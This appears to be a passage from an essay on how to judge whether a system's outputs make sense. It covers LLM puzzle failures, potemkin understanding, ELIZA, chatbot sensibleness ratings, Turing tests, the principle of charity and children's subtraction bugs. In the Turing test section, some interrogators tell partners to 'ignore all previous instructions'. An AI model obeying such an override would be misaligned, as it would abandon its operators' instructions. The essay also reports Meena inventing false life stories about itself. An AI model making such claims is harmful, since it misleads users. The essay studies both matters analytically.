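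A model that stops early hasn't given a correct solution to the puzzle, but it may still have been consistent in following the rules. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models did break rules, and long before they ran out of room. With eight discs, the first forbidden move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, which keeping the answer short doesn't explain. Writing a program is also a somewhat different ability, since the standard program for this puzzle is widely available and the computer tracks the discs.

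One mistake ruins a whole answer, which better explains some of the sudden failures. Utsho and colleagues note that if each move is right with probability *p*, the chance of getting all *L* moves right is about *p* to the power *L*. The following figures assume a Tower of Hanoi player who gets 99% of moves right.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
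| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

This player gets no worse at choosing moves as the puzzle grows, but its success rate falls from 73% with five discs to almost zero with nine. Since "consistently" in a cogency condition means nearly always, the player could meet the condition for making permitted moves and still hardly ever solve the nine-disc puzzle.

The same explanation doesn't work for the river crossing with three pairs. A player that got 99% of its crossings right would complete all eleven about 90% of the time. To succeed less than 5% of the time, it would have to get about a quarter of its crossings wrong.

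### What later models did

The failure with three pairs was temporary. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. According to the paper, any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds at least four people, but at most five pairs can cross with a boat for three, and at most three pairs with a boat for two.

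Gemini had little trouble with the boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that the earlier models had failed to solve. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings, but it repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so each actor is always with the right agent. The hardest puzzles for Gemini were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where far fewer plans work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how well a system has to keep track of the constraints.

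The Tower of Hanoi remained difficult even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to struggle at around eight discs. They also had two copies of the model take turns. In most of these trials, the pair made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

Utsho and colleagues tested a later group of models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a certain size. They had predicted that a system that reasons would get worse gradually, while one that relies on familiar patterns would fail abruptly. But the player in the table above also fails abruptly, although its moves are equally reliable at every size. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have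 to check whether the error rate *per move* rises as the puzzle grows.

### Defining a concept and using it

So far, consistency has meant that a plan agrees with the givens of a puzzle. A system's outputs should also agree with one another when it uses the same word for different purposes. Someone who correctly explains that an ABAB poem rhymes its first line with its third and its second with its fourth should not then give an example that doesn't rhyme.

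GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, did this, and when asked, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin their argument with exams, which can't ask about every possible use of a concept but don't need to, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. They call such a set of questions a *keystone*.

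Let *f* be a function that marks each possible definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the one that marks them all correctly. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if any *f* that a human might have is identical to *f*\* whenever it agrees with *f*\* on *S*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but disagrees with it elsewhere. If that can happen, passing an exam designed for people does not show that a model understands the subject.

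Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models first had to define each concept, which they did correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples of the concept, produce their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. After a correct definition, they got 40% of both the production and the editing tasks wrong, and about 27.5% of the recognition tasks. The paper reports the recognition figure as 0.55, on a doubled scale where guessing would score 1.

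These errors could have come from a stable but slightly wrong concept, like that of the person with the 5-8-5 haiku. An interpreter could make sense of that person's haiku by taking "haiku" to mean a poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, as a teacher might make sense of a pupil who always subtracts by the same faulty rule. Reinterpreting the word doesn't help if a system produces something as an example of a concept and then denies that it is one.

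The researchers therefore asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. On the same doubled scale, the average incoherence score was 0.22, so the answers conflicted about 11% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

Another test had models write new questions on a topic, answer them, and then mark their own answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not mark this answer correct. The average score was 0.62, which means the mark conflicted with the answer about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model that marks its own wrong answer as correct produces no conflict.

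One objection is that a definition is a weak keystone, since students can also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding recognition questions to the keystone, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. Another objection is that people might find the tasks hard too. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. The examples are persuasive for the rhymes, but a measured human error rate would be more convincing, especially for psychology, where the models had to judge whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias. Experts labelled those posts, but people who understand a bias can disagree about whether a given post shows it.

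The two tests of self-agreement also rank the same models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were by far the worst on incoherence but had two of the three best scores when marking their own answers. Gemini 2.0 had a low incoherence score of 0.09 but the worst marking score, 0.86. The marking test included answers that the models had made slightly wrong on purpose, so a model that approved of everything would score 1. Gemini's result may reflect a tendency to accept any answer it is given, more than confusion about the concepts.

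## Making sense in conversation and in dealings with the world

A program can check whether an equation is true or whether a river crossing is permitted. It can't check most conversation this way, because questions, orders, swear words and jokes are neither true nor false. But an order like "Shut the door" makes little sense if the door is already shut. Haugeland concludes that some other kind of appropriateness must matter in these cases, and that even statements need more than truth. If someone interrupts a discussion of a friend's illness to say that water is wet, the remark is true but inappropriate, and the others will wonder what is wrong with the speaker.

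We have already seen some replies to Haugeland's question about the capital of Illinois. The table adds another of his examples, a request about mustard.

| Reply | True or false? | Sensible as a reply? |
|---|---|---|
| "It is Springfield" | True | Yes |
| "I don't know" | Depends on the speaker | Yes |
| "It is Chicago" | False | Partly, since it is at least an answer |
| "2 + 7 = 9" | True | No |
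| A request about mustard | Neither | No |

Conversation needs a standard other than truth, because a system could meet that one by responding to every question with a correct sum. Its outputs may well be sums, and reading them that way is a good interpretation, but they are not evidence that the system is answering the questions.

Haugeland mentions that a few philosophers, notably Donald Davidson, prefer to rely on the truth of simple statements to judge interpretations. His own list adds conditions on inference, contact with the surroundings, cooperation and the circumstances in which people speak. Some writers call these further conditions pragmatic and keep the word "semantic" for matters such as truth. Haugeland doesn't think much depends on the label, because the conditions all affect whether an interpretation is acceptable.

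### Inference, reports and actions

Haugeland's requirement of rationality includes drawing obvious conclusions, as well as solving puzzles and avoiding contradictions. It should be fairly easy to get a system to draw a conclusion that is obvious from what it already accepts, even when the conclusion doesn't follow by logic. Suppose a household robot accepts that guests are coming at seven and that the oven is broken. If someone asks whether to buy a chicken for roasting, the robot should advise against it. A person would see the problem at once, although logic alone doesn't rule out buying the chicken, since a neighbour might lend an oven.

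Haugeland also expects a system to form new goals from the ones it has. If the robot wants to serve soup with bread and finds there is no bread, it should want to get some. If it never forms new goals this way, we have less reason to read its tokens as being about bread or dinner.

A robot also has transducers, Haugeland's term for the parts that connect its tokens to the world. An input transducer, such as a camera with software that recognises objects, adds tokens in response to physical events. An output transducer, such as a motor, turns tokens into physical behaviour. Haugeland counts both as part of the system when an interpreter asks whether the system makes sense. Other things being equal, the tokens read as reports should be correct, and those read as decisions should lead to the actions decided on.

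If a certain token appears in the system whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpreter could read it as "Lo, a flaming giraffe", but then the system would be wrong every time, and Haugeland would blame the interpretation. He takes this condition on reports from Quine and remarks that Quine didn't mention the matching condition on actions. That condition would count against reading a token as "I'll put the cup on the shelf" if a robot always responded to it by opening a window.

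These conditions can show that an interpretation is wrong when conversation alone would not. A system could tell a long, coherent story about flaming giraffes running past, and nobody would find a fault in it without checking whether any were there.

The reconstruction of the cogency condition in symbols judged an output *o* only against the interpreted context *I*(*c*). To include the surroundings, let *w* be the situation in which the system produces *o*. The requirement is then

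(*w*, *I*(*c*), *I*(*o*)) ∈ *R*

for nearly all the situations and contexts that the system could meet. The same words after the same conversation can now be reasonable in one situation and unreasonable in another. "There's a rabbit" needs a rabbit.

### Cooperation and felicity

Haugeland adds that a system that converses should make cooperative contributions, a condition he takes from the philosopher H. Paul Grice. Answering the question is the most basic case, but a relevant and true answer can still be uncooperative. For example, "England" is too vague an answer to a taxi driver who asks where a passenger lives, and a full postal address is too detailed for a stranger on a plane who asks the same question. Haugeland also mentions the manner of a reply, how it relates to the topic, and whether it is rude, obvious or funny.

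Cooperation is a matter of degree and judgment. People often evade questions, and an evasive answer can make sense when we know what the speaker wants to hide. But the interpreter has to specify that goal beforehand, as with the father playing noughts and crosses. Otherwise, any irrelevant reply could pass as an attempt to be annoying.

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that many things people do with words have prerequisites, which he called felicity conditions. Haugeland gives examples that go wrong because a prerequisite is missing, not because the speaker has said something false: making a promise that nobody could keep, threatening people with something they want anyway, giving orders without the authority to do so, proposing marriage to one's own spouse, and offering to sell the planet Mars. A few such lapses make a speaker look foolish or dishonest. If a system ignored the prerequisites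 all the time, Haugeland thinks its outputs would stop making sense, and it would be a bad interpretation to read them as promises and proposals.

Felicity often depends on facts that do not appear in the conversation. Suppose two shops use the same chatbot, and in both it promises a customer a refund in the same words. If only one shop has authorised it to give refunds, only one of the promises is felicitous. An interpreter with only the transcripts could not tell which.

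### A standard nobody has written down

Haugeland lists conditions that matter but gives no rule for combining them. He had no satisfactory account of making sense, and he found very little theory about what makes a long conversation, the plot of a play or a scholarly essay coherent. He called this problem one of the deepest challenges facing cognitive science.

He refers readers to his paper *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) for the difficulties. The paper says they arise because the sense of what someone says depends on the whole situation and on background knowledge. Many people would accept only a weaker claim. *How Do Sentences Do It?* describes the common view that context plays a part which the sentence itself clearly specifies. On this view, we use context to work out who "I" is, when "now" is, and which meaning of an ambiguous word the speaker has in mind.

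The common view does not cover the following exchange so easily. Someone asks, "Is there any milk?" and hears, "The shop shuts at six." Context has to settle which shop is meant, as the common view allows. But at half past five the reply is advice to hurry, while at nine in the evening it means that there will be no milk until tomorrow. If there is a full bottle on the table, the reply is baffling. No word in the sentence requires the listener to fill in the current time or what is on the table.

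Background knowledge matters even within a sentence. In "Anna put the cake in the fridge because it was melting", the word "it" refers to the cake. If we change "melting" to "empty", "it" refers to the fridge. The grammar is the same in both, so the difference has to come from what people know about cakes and fridges. Haugeland contrasts formal games, where only the tokens and positions count, with politics and courtship, where just about anything could be relevant. Conversation seems to be like politics and courtship in this respect, so anyone who tried to write down *R* for conversation would have to anticipate all the facts that might ever matter.

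An experimenter can test whether a system meets the standard even if nobody can state it, because people apply many standards that they cannot state. Most English speakers notice that something is wrong with "a red big balloon", and few could give the rule for adjective order, but they could still judge well whether a foreign student had mastered it. In the same way, an experimenter can ask competent speakers to judge a system's replies and see how far the judges agree.

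Relying on human judges is nonetheless a considerable loss. A program can check a million chess moves overnight, and a proof can cover every equation a calculator will print, but human judges can read only a small sample of replies. When two judges disagree, there is no written standard to show which one is wrong. Judges may also read into the replies some of the sense that the system is supposed to supply.

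### ELIZA's users

This danger became apparent with ELIZA, one of the first programs that people could talk to. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed it at MIT between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not a chatbot. ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist.

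*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looked for key words in what the user typed. A key word triggered a rule that took the sentence apart, and a second rule built a reply from the pieces. For example, a pair of rules could pick out whatever follows "I am" and put it after "How long have you been". The user types "I am unhappy" and reads "How long have you been unhappy?", which a therapist might ask. The same rules would turn "I am late for my train" into "How long have you been late for your train?" *ELIZA* also lists the technical problem of how to reply when the user's words contain no key word, where a remark like "Please go on" will usually do.

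Simulating a therapist made the program's task much easier. Therapists often answer a question with a question, and they can ask about almost anything a patient mentions. "Why do you ask?" is a tolerable reply to the question about Illinois from a therapist, but not from a geography teacher. The domain standard for a therapist's half of a conversation therefore rules out very few replies, so a system shows little by meeting it.

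Users also helped make sense of the program's replies. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, observes that a puzzling reply may improve a person's image of their conversational partner, because they think up a more complicated reading that makes the reply reasonable. Suppose a man complains about his printer and the program responds, "Tell me more about your family." He may decide that this is a shrewd question about why small failures make him so angry. Weizenbaum adds that when such excuses become too massive or contradict one another, the image may crumble, and the user concludes that his partner is not so clever after all.

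The man with the printer is like an interpreter who picks a new code table for each of Haugeland's equations, except that he does it without noticing. An experimenter could find out how much of the sense judges supply by secretly swapping some of a system's replies for replies it gave in other conversations. If the judges found the swapped replies about as sensible as the rest, they would be supplying the sense themselves.

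### Rating replies for sense

Half a century later, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, turned making sense into something close to a routine measurement. To test Meena, a chatbot they had built at Google, they asked paid workers to use common sense to judge whether a reply was completely reasonable in context. The workers were to label a reply as not making sense if anything about it seemed off, whether it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. The wording of this "sensibleness" question is very close to Haugeland's.

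The researchers asked this question in two settings. In one, each system replied to the same 1,477 conversation excerpts, each one to three turns long, and five workers judged each reply. In the other, workers chatted freely with a system for 14 to 28 turns. They knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot, so they were not trying to detect a machine posing as a human. The researchers also collected replies and conversations from people for comparison.

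| Who replied | Setting | Replies that made sense |
|---|---|---|
| People | Free conversation | 97% |
| People | Fixed snatches | 94% |
| Mitsuku | Free conversation | 72% |
| GenericBot | Fixed snatches | 70% |
| DialoGPT | Fixed snatches | 62% |
| DialoGPT | Free conversation | 57% |
| XiaoIce | Free conversation | 45% |

The human score helps define "consistently". People fell short of 100% because they misunderstood each other, made jokes that failed or lacked some shared background. If lapses were independent, a speaker who made sense 97% of the time would give seven sensible replies in a row in about 81% of conversations. Other versions of the chatbot Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, five times, but the version tested would do this in only about 10% of conversations.

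GenericBot, a trick system that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", still beat DialoGPT, a neural network trained for conversation. Haugeland was right that "I don't know" is a sensible reply to a question about Illinois, but it is much less sensible as the reply to every question for half an hour. The judges never saw GenericBot repeat itself, because it was tested on fixed snatches of conversation in which someone else had written the earlier turns. A test of single replies can therefore miss a failure that is obvious in the system's outputs as a whole.

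To deal with GenericBot, Adiwardana and colleagues added a question about whether a sensible reply was also specific to its context. If someone says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. None of GenericBot's replies passed. In free conversation, the best version of Meena averaged 79% across sensibleness and specificity, compared with 86% for people and 56% for Mitsuku. These figures are for an early generation of neural chatbots, but the questions remain a good model of how to test a standard without defining it.

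How well did the judges agree? On sensibleness, the workers gave the same label 76% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because people who label at random will often agree by accident. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The workers' alpha was 0.42. If they disagreed 24% of the time, chance would have produced about 41% disagreement, so they disagreed a little over half as often as chance would predict. On specificity, alpha was only 0.30. Averages over hundreds of replies can be stable even when judges disagree about many individual replies, but they depend on who the judges are. When four volunteers re-labelled some of XiaoIce's conversations, which were in Mandarin, they judged that 53% of its replies made sense, compared with the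 workers' 45% for the full set.

The question also combines two kinds of error that Haugeland distinguishes. A worker who followed the instructions would give the same label to "It is Chicago", because it is factually wrong, and to "2 + 7 = 9", because it is out of context. Yet only the second casts doubt on whether the system is answering the question it was asked.

The workers also could not check a chatbot's claims about itself. Adiwardana and colleagues print ten answers that their model, Meena, generated to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" In one, the speaker moved to Hawaii a year ago and is studying marine biology. In others, the speaker lives in California, comes from the Pacific Northwest or was born in the desert. Each answer makes sense as a line for a character in a conversation, but as reports they are much like the flaming giraffe. None is correct about Meena, which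 had never been to a beach, and they would be hard to combine into one speaker's life.

### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 that avoids any question about sense. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to persuade the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator talked to both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose one as the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

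Some of the language models received only minimal instructions and background information for the game. Others also had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. They later ran 396 fifteen-minute games. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

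| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators did not tell it from a person significantly better than chance. An experiment too weak to detect any difference could also produce that result, but these interrogators recognised ELIZA most of the time. GPT-4.5 did more than pass. Interrogators picked it as the human well over half the time, so they did respond to some difference between it and the people, but took that difference as a sign of humanity.

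The lowest-scoring systems in the table are more informative for a cogency condition than the highest-scoring ones. Interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human about as often as GPT-4o, although nobody who compared the two would say that ELIZA's replies make as much sense. Many who chose ELIZA did so because it didn't behave like an AI system. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." GPT-4.5 also won twice as often with the persona as without it, but adopting a persona that uses slang is very unlikely to have doubled its ability to give reasonable replies. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a partner fits the interrogator's expectations of people and machines.

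The interrogators' methods support this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often cited style, such as typing errors. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics improved accuracy or whether better interrogators happened to choose them. But a cogency condition ought to cover such contexts, since a person who receives a line of random letters will usually ask what is going on.

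The test shows that these models can hold a short conversation without ordinary people identifying them as machines, even over a median of 22 messages in the longer games. That would be very hard for a system whose replies often made no sense. The test leaves out most of what Haugeland asked for beyond conversation, because the machine never has to report what is in front of it or do anything it says it will do. Like any test that uses only transcripts, it also could not detect the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which just looks up its replies.

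A machine can also fail a Turing test by giving a reply that makes sense. In 19% of games, the interrogator asked directly whether a partner was human. A machine that answered "No, I'm a language model" would lose, even though its reply was true, relevant and cooperative.

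## How much error an interpretation can absorb

Every domain standard we have looked at has to allow for failures. Abhimanyu Mishra put a queen on the wrong square and was still playing chess, and people chatting freely make sense in only about 97% of their replies. Some philosophers have looked for one standard that would cover all these activities. Most of their proposals are versions of the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should prefer readings on which the speaker is mostly right or rational. They differ over which mistakes an interpreter may attribute to the speaker, and therefore over how much error an interpretation can absorb.

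### A man who thinks the sun is small

Suppose a linguist is learning a language with no dictionary and no bilingual speaker. Philosophers call her task *radical interpretation*. A man says something that, on her best guess so far, means "The sun is smaller than that hill." Her translations of his words for "smaller than" and "hill" have fitted dozens of other remarks. She could keep her guess and attribute a false belief to him. Or she could decide that his word for the sun means only the patch of brightness he sees in the sky, in which case he is right.

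The philosopher N. L. Wilson, who named the principle of charity in 1959, told interpreters to choose the reading that makes as many of a speaker's statements true as possible. If the two readings do equally well everywhere else, an interpreter following this rule would choose the patch of brightness, because that reading makes one more statement true.

Quine used charity mainly to protect logic. He thought that if a translation has people asserting obvious contradictions, the translation is more likely to be at fault than the people. The old man hasn't contradicted himself, so Quine's version allows both readings. Davidson applied charity to beliefs in general. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* explains that Quine wanted to map one language onto another, whereas Davidson wanted to know what evidence would let an interpreter make speakers intelligible. Davidson's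 interpreter looks for as much agreement with herself as she can find, because disagreement makes sense only against a background of shared beliefs. The linguist can say that the old man is wrong about the sun only if he agrees with her about much else, such as that it is bright and rises every morning, and a single false belief leaves that background intact.

However, a statement can be true even if the interpreter disagrees with it. The same paper describes imaginary creatures much like us but with the eyes of bees, which detect ultraviolet light. They might say that two petals differ in colour when the petals look identical to us. An interpreter who insisted on agreement would count this as a mistake, even though some knowledge of optics would show that it was true.

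Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in 1973, the *principle of humanity*. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* describes an interpreter who assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to reality, and who attributes to the speaker the attitudes the interpreter would expect to have in the speaker's circumstances. Someone who knew no astronomy and saw the sun set behind a hill every evening could easily think it was a small object nearby. Grandy's principle therefore favours attributing this false belief to them, which seems the better interpretation.

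In 1974, David Lewis imposed several constraints at once. The interpreter should attribute the beliefs that a person with the speaker's history ought to have, and these beliefs, together with the speaker's desires, should give him good reasons for what he does. His words should have meanings that fit together systematically, and what he says should normally express what he believes. So the old man's actions count as evidence too. If he once set out to walk to the place where the sun goes down, the false belief, not the patch of brightness, explains his journey.

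Dennett's intentional stance gives a similar result. The interpreter works out what a rational agent in the old man's position would believe and want, and then predicts what he will do. The linguist can ask him whether a long enough ladder would reach the sun. He should say yes if he takes the sun for a small object nearby, but find the suggestion silly if he is talking about a patch of brightness.

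The principle of humanity has its own problem if we use it to define belief. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. The child realises that his father has beliefs about it that the child himself could not express. If attributing a belief to someone meant saying that he is in a state that would make *me* say a certain thing, the child's thought would contradict itself. But an interpreter can use the principle to choose between readings without defining belief this way.

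Truth can't be the general standard for interpretation, because chess moves and questions are neither true nor false. The principles of humanity and rationality apply to both. These principles explain why a father who wants his daughter to win at noughts and crosses leaves a square open, but nobody could work out the rules of the game from them. An interpreter therefore still needs a standard for each activity, and the general principles help her decide when to adjust it.

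### 304 minus 157

Now suppose a child is given 304 − 157 and writes 253. The correct answer is 147. The child has taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 7 − 4 = 3, 5 − 0 = 5 and 3 − 1 = 2. If *t* is the top digit of a column and *b* the bottom digit, the child writes

|*t* − *b*|,

the difference between the two digits whichever is on top. We can now predict that for 523 − 268 the child will write 345 instead of 255.

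Teachers still see this mistake. EQAP's *Recommendations for teachers*, which discusses a 2021 assessment of Pacific island pupils, lists 321 as a wrong answer to 324 − 45 and gives the same explanation.

A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column will get some answers wrong, but those answers are still good evidence of what the child's marks mean. For 304 − 157, the child writes 3 in the units column. If the child's "7" meant eight, the rule would give 4. The rule fits the child's answers only if the digits have their ordinary values. The child therefore fails the cogency condition for subtraction, but we can still interpret the marks as numerals.

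Wilson's rule has trouble with this case because an interpreter could make every answer true by deciding that the child uses the minus sign to mean "write down the difference in each column." On that approach, no pupil with a consistent rule would ever get a subtraction wrong. The principle of humanity works better because the interpreter considers where the child learned the sign. The child is trying to do what the teacher does and would probably accept correction. We could also ask the child to check the answer by adding 253 and 157, which gives 410, not 304.

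Even this may not settle what every child means. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, thinks most primary school pupils only vaguely understand how the written procedure depends on tens and units. A child who sees no connection between the procedure and taking things away might not care that the check fails.

### Slips, bugs and noise

VanLehn distinguishes slips from systematic errors. A *slip* is an accidental mistake that experts also make, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5, while a systematic error comes from following a faulty procedure. VanLehn credits a 1978 article by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton with describing systematic errors precisely as *bugs*, which are small changes to a correct procedure that reproduce a pupil's wrong answers digit for digit. By 1983, researchers had found 76 bugs in subtraction.

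An interpreter can still predict most of a system's outputs when its errors are occasional or systematic, but not when they are random. Let *r*(*c*) be the right output in context *c*, and *s*(*c*) the output that the system gives. With occasional errors, *s*(*c*) = *r*(*c*) for nearly all contexts. With systematic errors, *s*(*c*) differs from *r*(*c*) in a whole class of contexts, but some other rule *q*, which the interpreter can state in advance using the meanings of the tokens, gives *s*(*c*) = *q*(*c*) for nearly all of them. With random errors, there is no such rule. If a child answers 304 − 157 with 88 on Monday, 612 on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday, the answers don't help us decide what the marks mean, because we could swap the meanings of "7" and "8" and predict the next answer just as well. We had the same problem with table F, under which all six of Haugeland's equations were false.

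Only random error therefore defeats an interpretation, and only if there is enough of it to outweigh everything else. The subtraction research shows that in practice it is hard to be sure an error is random.

A program called Debuggy looked for bugs in 1,147 pupils' tests by trying combinations from a stored list. It found one or more bugs in 375 of the tests. The most common was the one in our example, which alone explained 103 tests. But Debuggy could not analyse 377 of the 1,013 tests in the larger of the two groups.

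Pupils in the smaller group took two tests on consecutive days, and each problem on the first test had a very similar one on the second. Debuggy could not analyse 44 of these 134 tests, about a third. VanLehn then compared the matched problems in the same tests by hand.

| What the hand analysis found | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| No errors | 10% |
| Correct procedure, with slips | 46% |
| One or more bugs, sometimes with slips | 26% |
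| Bugs that changed during the test | 10% |
| Errors that could not be analysed | 8% |

Most of the apparent noise in Debuggy's analysis had a pattern. VanLehn admits that, unlike the program, he could have been hoping to find particular bugs, so some of the improvement may reflect wishful thinking. But the matched problems gave him a real advantage, since a mistake on only one of two similar problems is probably a slip.

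*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) suggests that the 10% whose bugs changed have an incomplete procedure and get stuck, for example when the top digit is smaller than the bottom one and they have not learned to borrow. They then improvise a *repair*. One is to swap the digits, which gives 253 for 304 − 157. Another is to write zero in each column where they are stuck, which gives 200. A pupil who switches between these repairs seems erratic, but always gets stuck in the same place. Of the 67 pupils who took both tests, only three had the same bugs on both days, while another twelve got stuck in the same places but did not always make the same repair. An interpreter who required identical mistakes every time would miss most of the pattern in these pupils' work.

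With enough rules to combine, an analyst could fit almost any short list of errors. Debuggy's list had 103 bugs before a further expansion, and these form 5,253 possible pairs. Brown and VanLehn guard against this problem by accepting a new bug only if it generates the answers to an entire test. In *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, Young and O'Shea (1981) instead added or removed rules in a computer model of correct subtraction. They accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that 10-year-olds made in over 1,500 problems, leaving aside mistakes in recalling number facts. VanLehn objects that "it is the theorist and not the theory that is doing the explaining" if a model is too easy to adjust.

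He tested his theory by having a program, Sierra, learn subtraction from formal versions of textbook lessons and generate the bugs that pupils ought to acquire. Some of these bugs were new to the researchers. When they added 44 to Debuggy's list and reanalysed the old tests, six turned up in pupils' work, two of them seven times each. Altogether, pupils had shown 25 of the 49 bugs that Sierra predicted. The theory was far from complete, because pupils had also shown 51 bugs that Sierra did not predict, but nobody had made up the six new bugs to fit pupils' answers.

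The lessons also explain some bugs that would otherwise seem bizarre. Six pupils always borrowed from the leftmost column, so that 365 − 109 came to 166 instead of 256. VanLehn points out that textbooks introduce borrowing with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is also the leftmost. A pupil who learned from those examples could reasonably conclude that borrowing is always from the leftmost column. The principle of humanity allows an interpreter to attribute this kind of error.

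The ratio of slips to bugs varies with the pupils and the method of classification. Watson, Lopes and colleagues studied 697 Portuguese schoolchildren and found that miscalculation was the most common type of error.

### Must a believer be rational?

Charity toward a speaker's reasoning is harder to defend than charity toward their beliefs about the sun, because it can require far more than anyone achieves. Fodor and Lepore identify several principles of charity in Dennett's work. The *truth principle* requires an interpreter to represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true, and the *coherence principle* requires her to represent them as mostly coherent. The *closure principle* is much stronger. If she represents the creature as believing *p*, and *p* entails *q*, she must also represent it as believing *q*.

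If closure held literally, anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win. Dennett treats closure as an idealisation. His interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and then lowers her expectations to suit the creature.

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that ideal rationality is the wrong place to start, because no finite creature could come close to it. Checking 100 logically independent beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, combinations. At a billion per second, this would take about 40 trillion years. Cherniak proposed a weaker condition, that a believer must make *some*, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from their beliefs that seem appropriate. If someone never drew any conclusions from what we took them to believe,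 we would have no reason to say they believed it.

Stephen Stich thinks even ordinary mistakes are a problem for Dennett's assumption of rationality. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) describes a boy who sells lemonade for twelve cents a glass, takes a quarter from a customer and hands back eleven cents instead of thirteen. It seems obvious that some false belief or faulty step caused the mistake. But a perfectly rational boy who knew the price and the coins would not have made it, so assuming this boy is rational doesn't help us find out what went wrong.

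Experiments on adults raise the same problem on a larger scale. Stich remarks in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that much of what psychologists have found would appall Aristotle, who thought of man as a rational animal. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

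A defender of charity could reply that the students took "a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was *not* a feminist, in which case their answer could be perfectly sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. More than half the people who saw this version still rated the conjunction as more probable. The reinterpretation may explain some of the answers, but not most of them. In a similar problem, far fewer people made the error when asked how many people out of a hundred fitted each description, so the error does not show that they were incapable of following the rule.

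If the students had answered at random, about half would have chosen each option. Their errors went strongly in one direction, which makes sense if they judged how well each description matched Linda. This explanation assumes that the students understood the story and knew what bank tellers and feminists are. The experiment is evidence against perfect rationality, but we can interpret the students' answers only if we assume they reasoned fairly well about nearly everything else.

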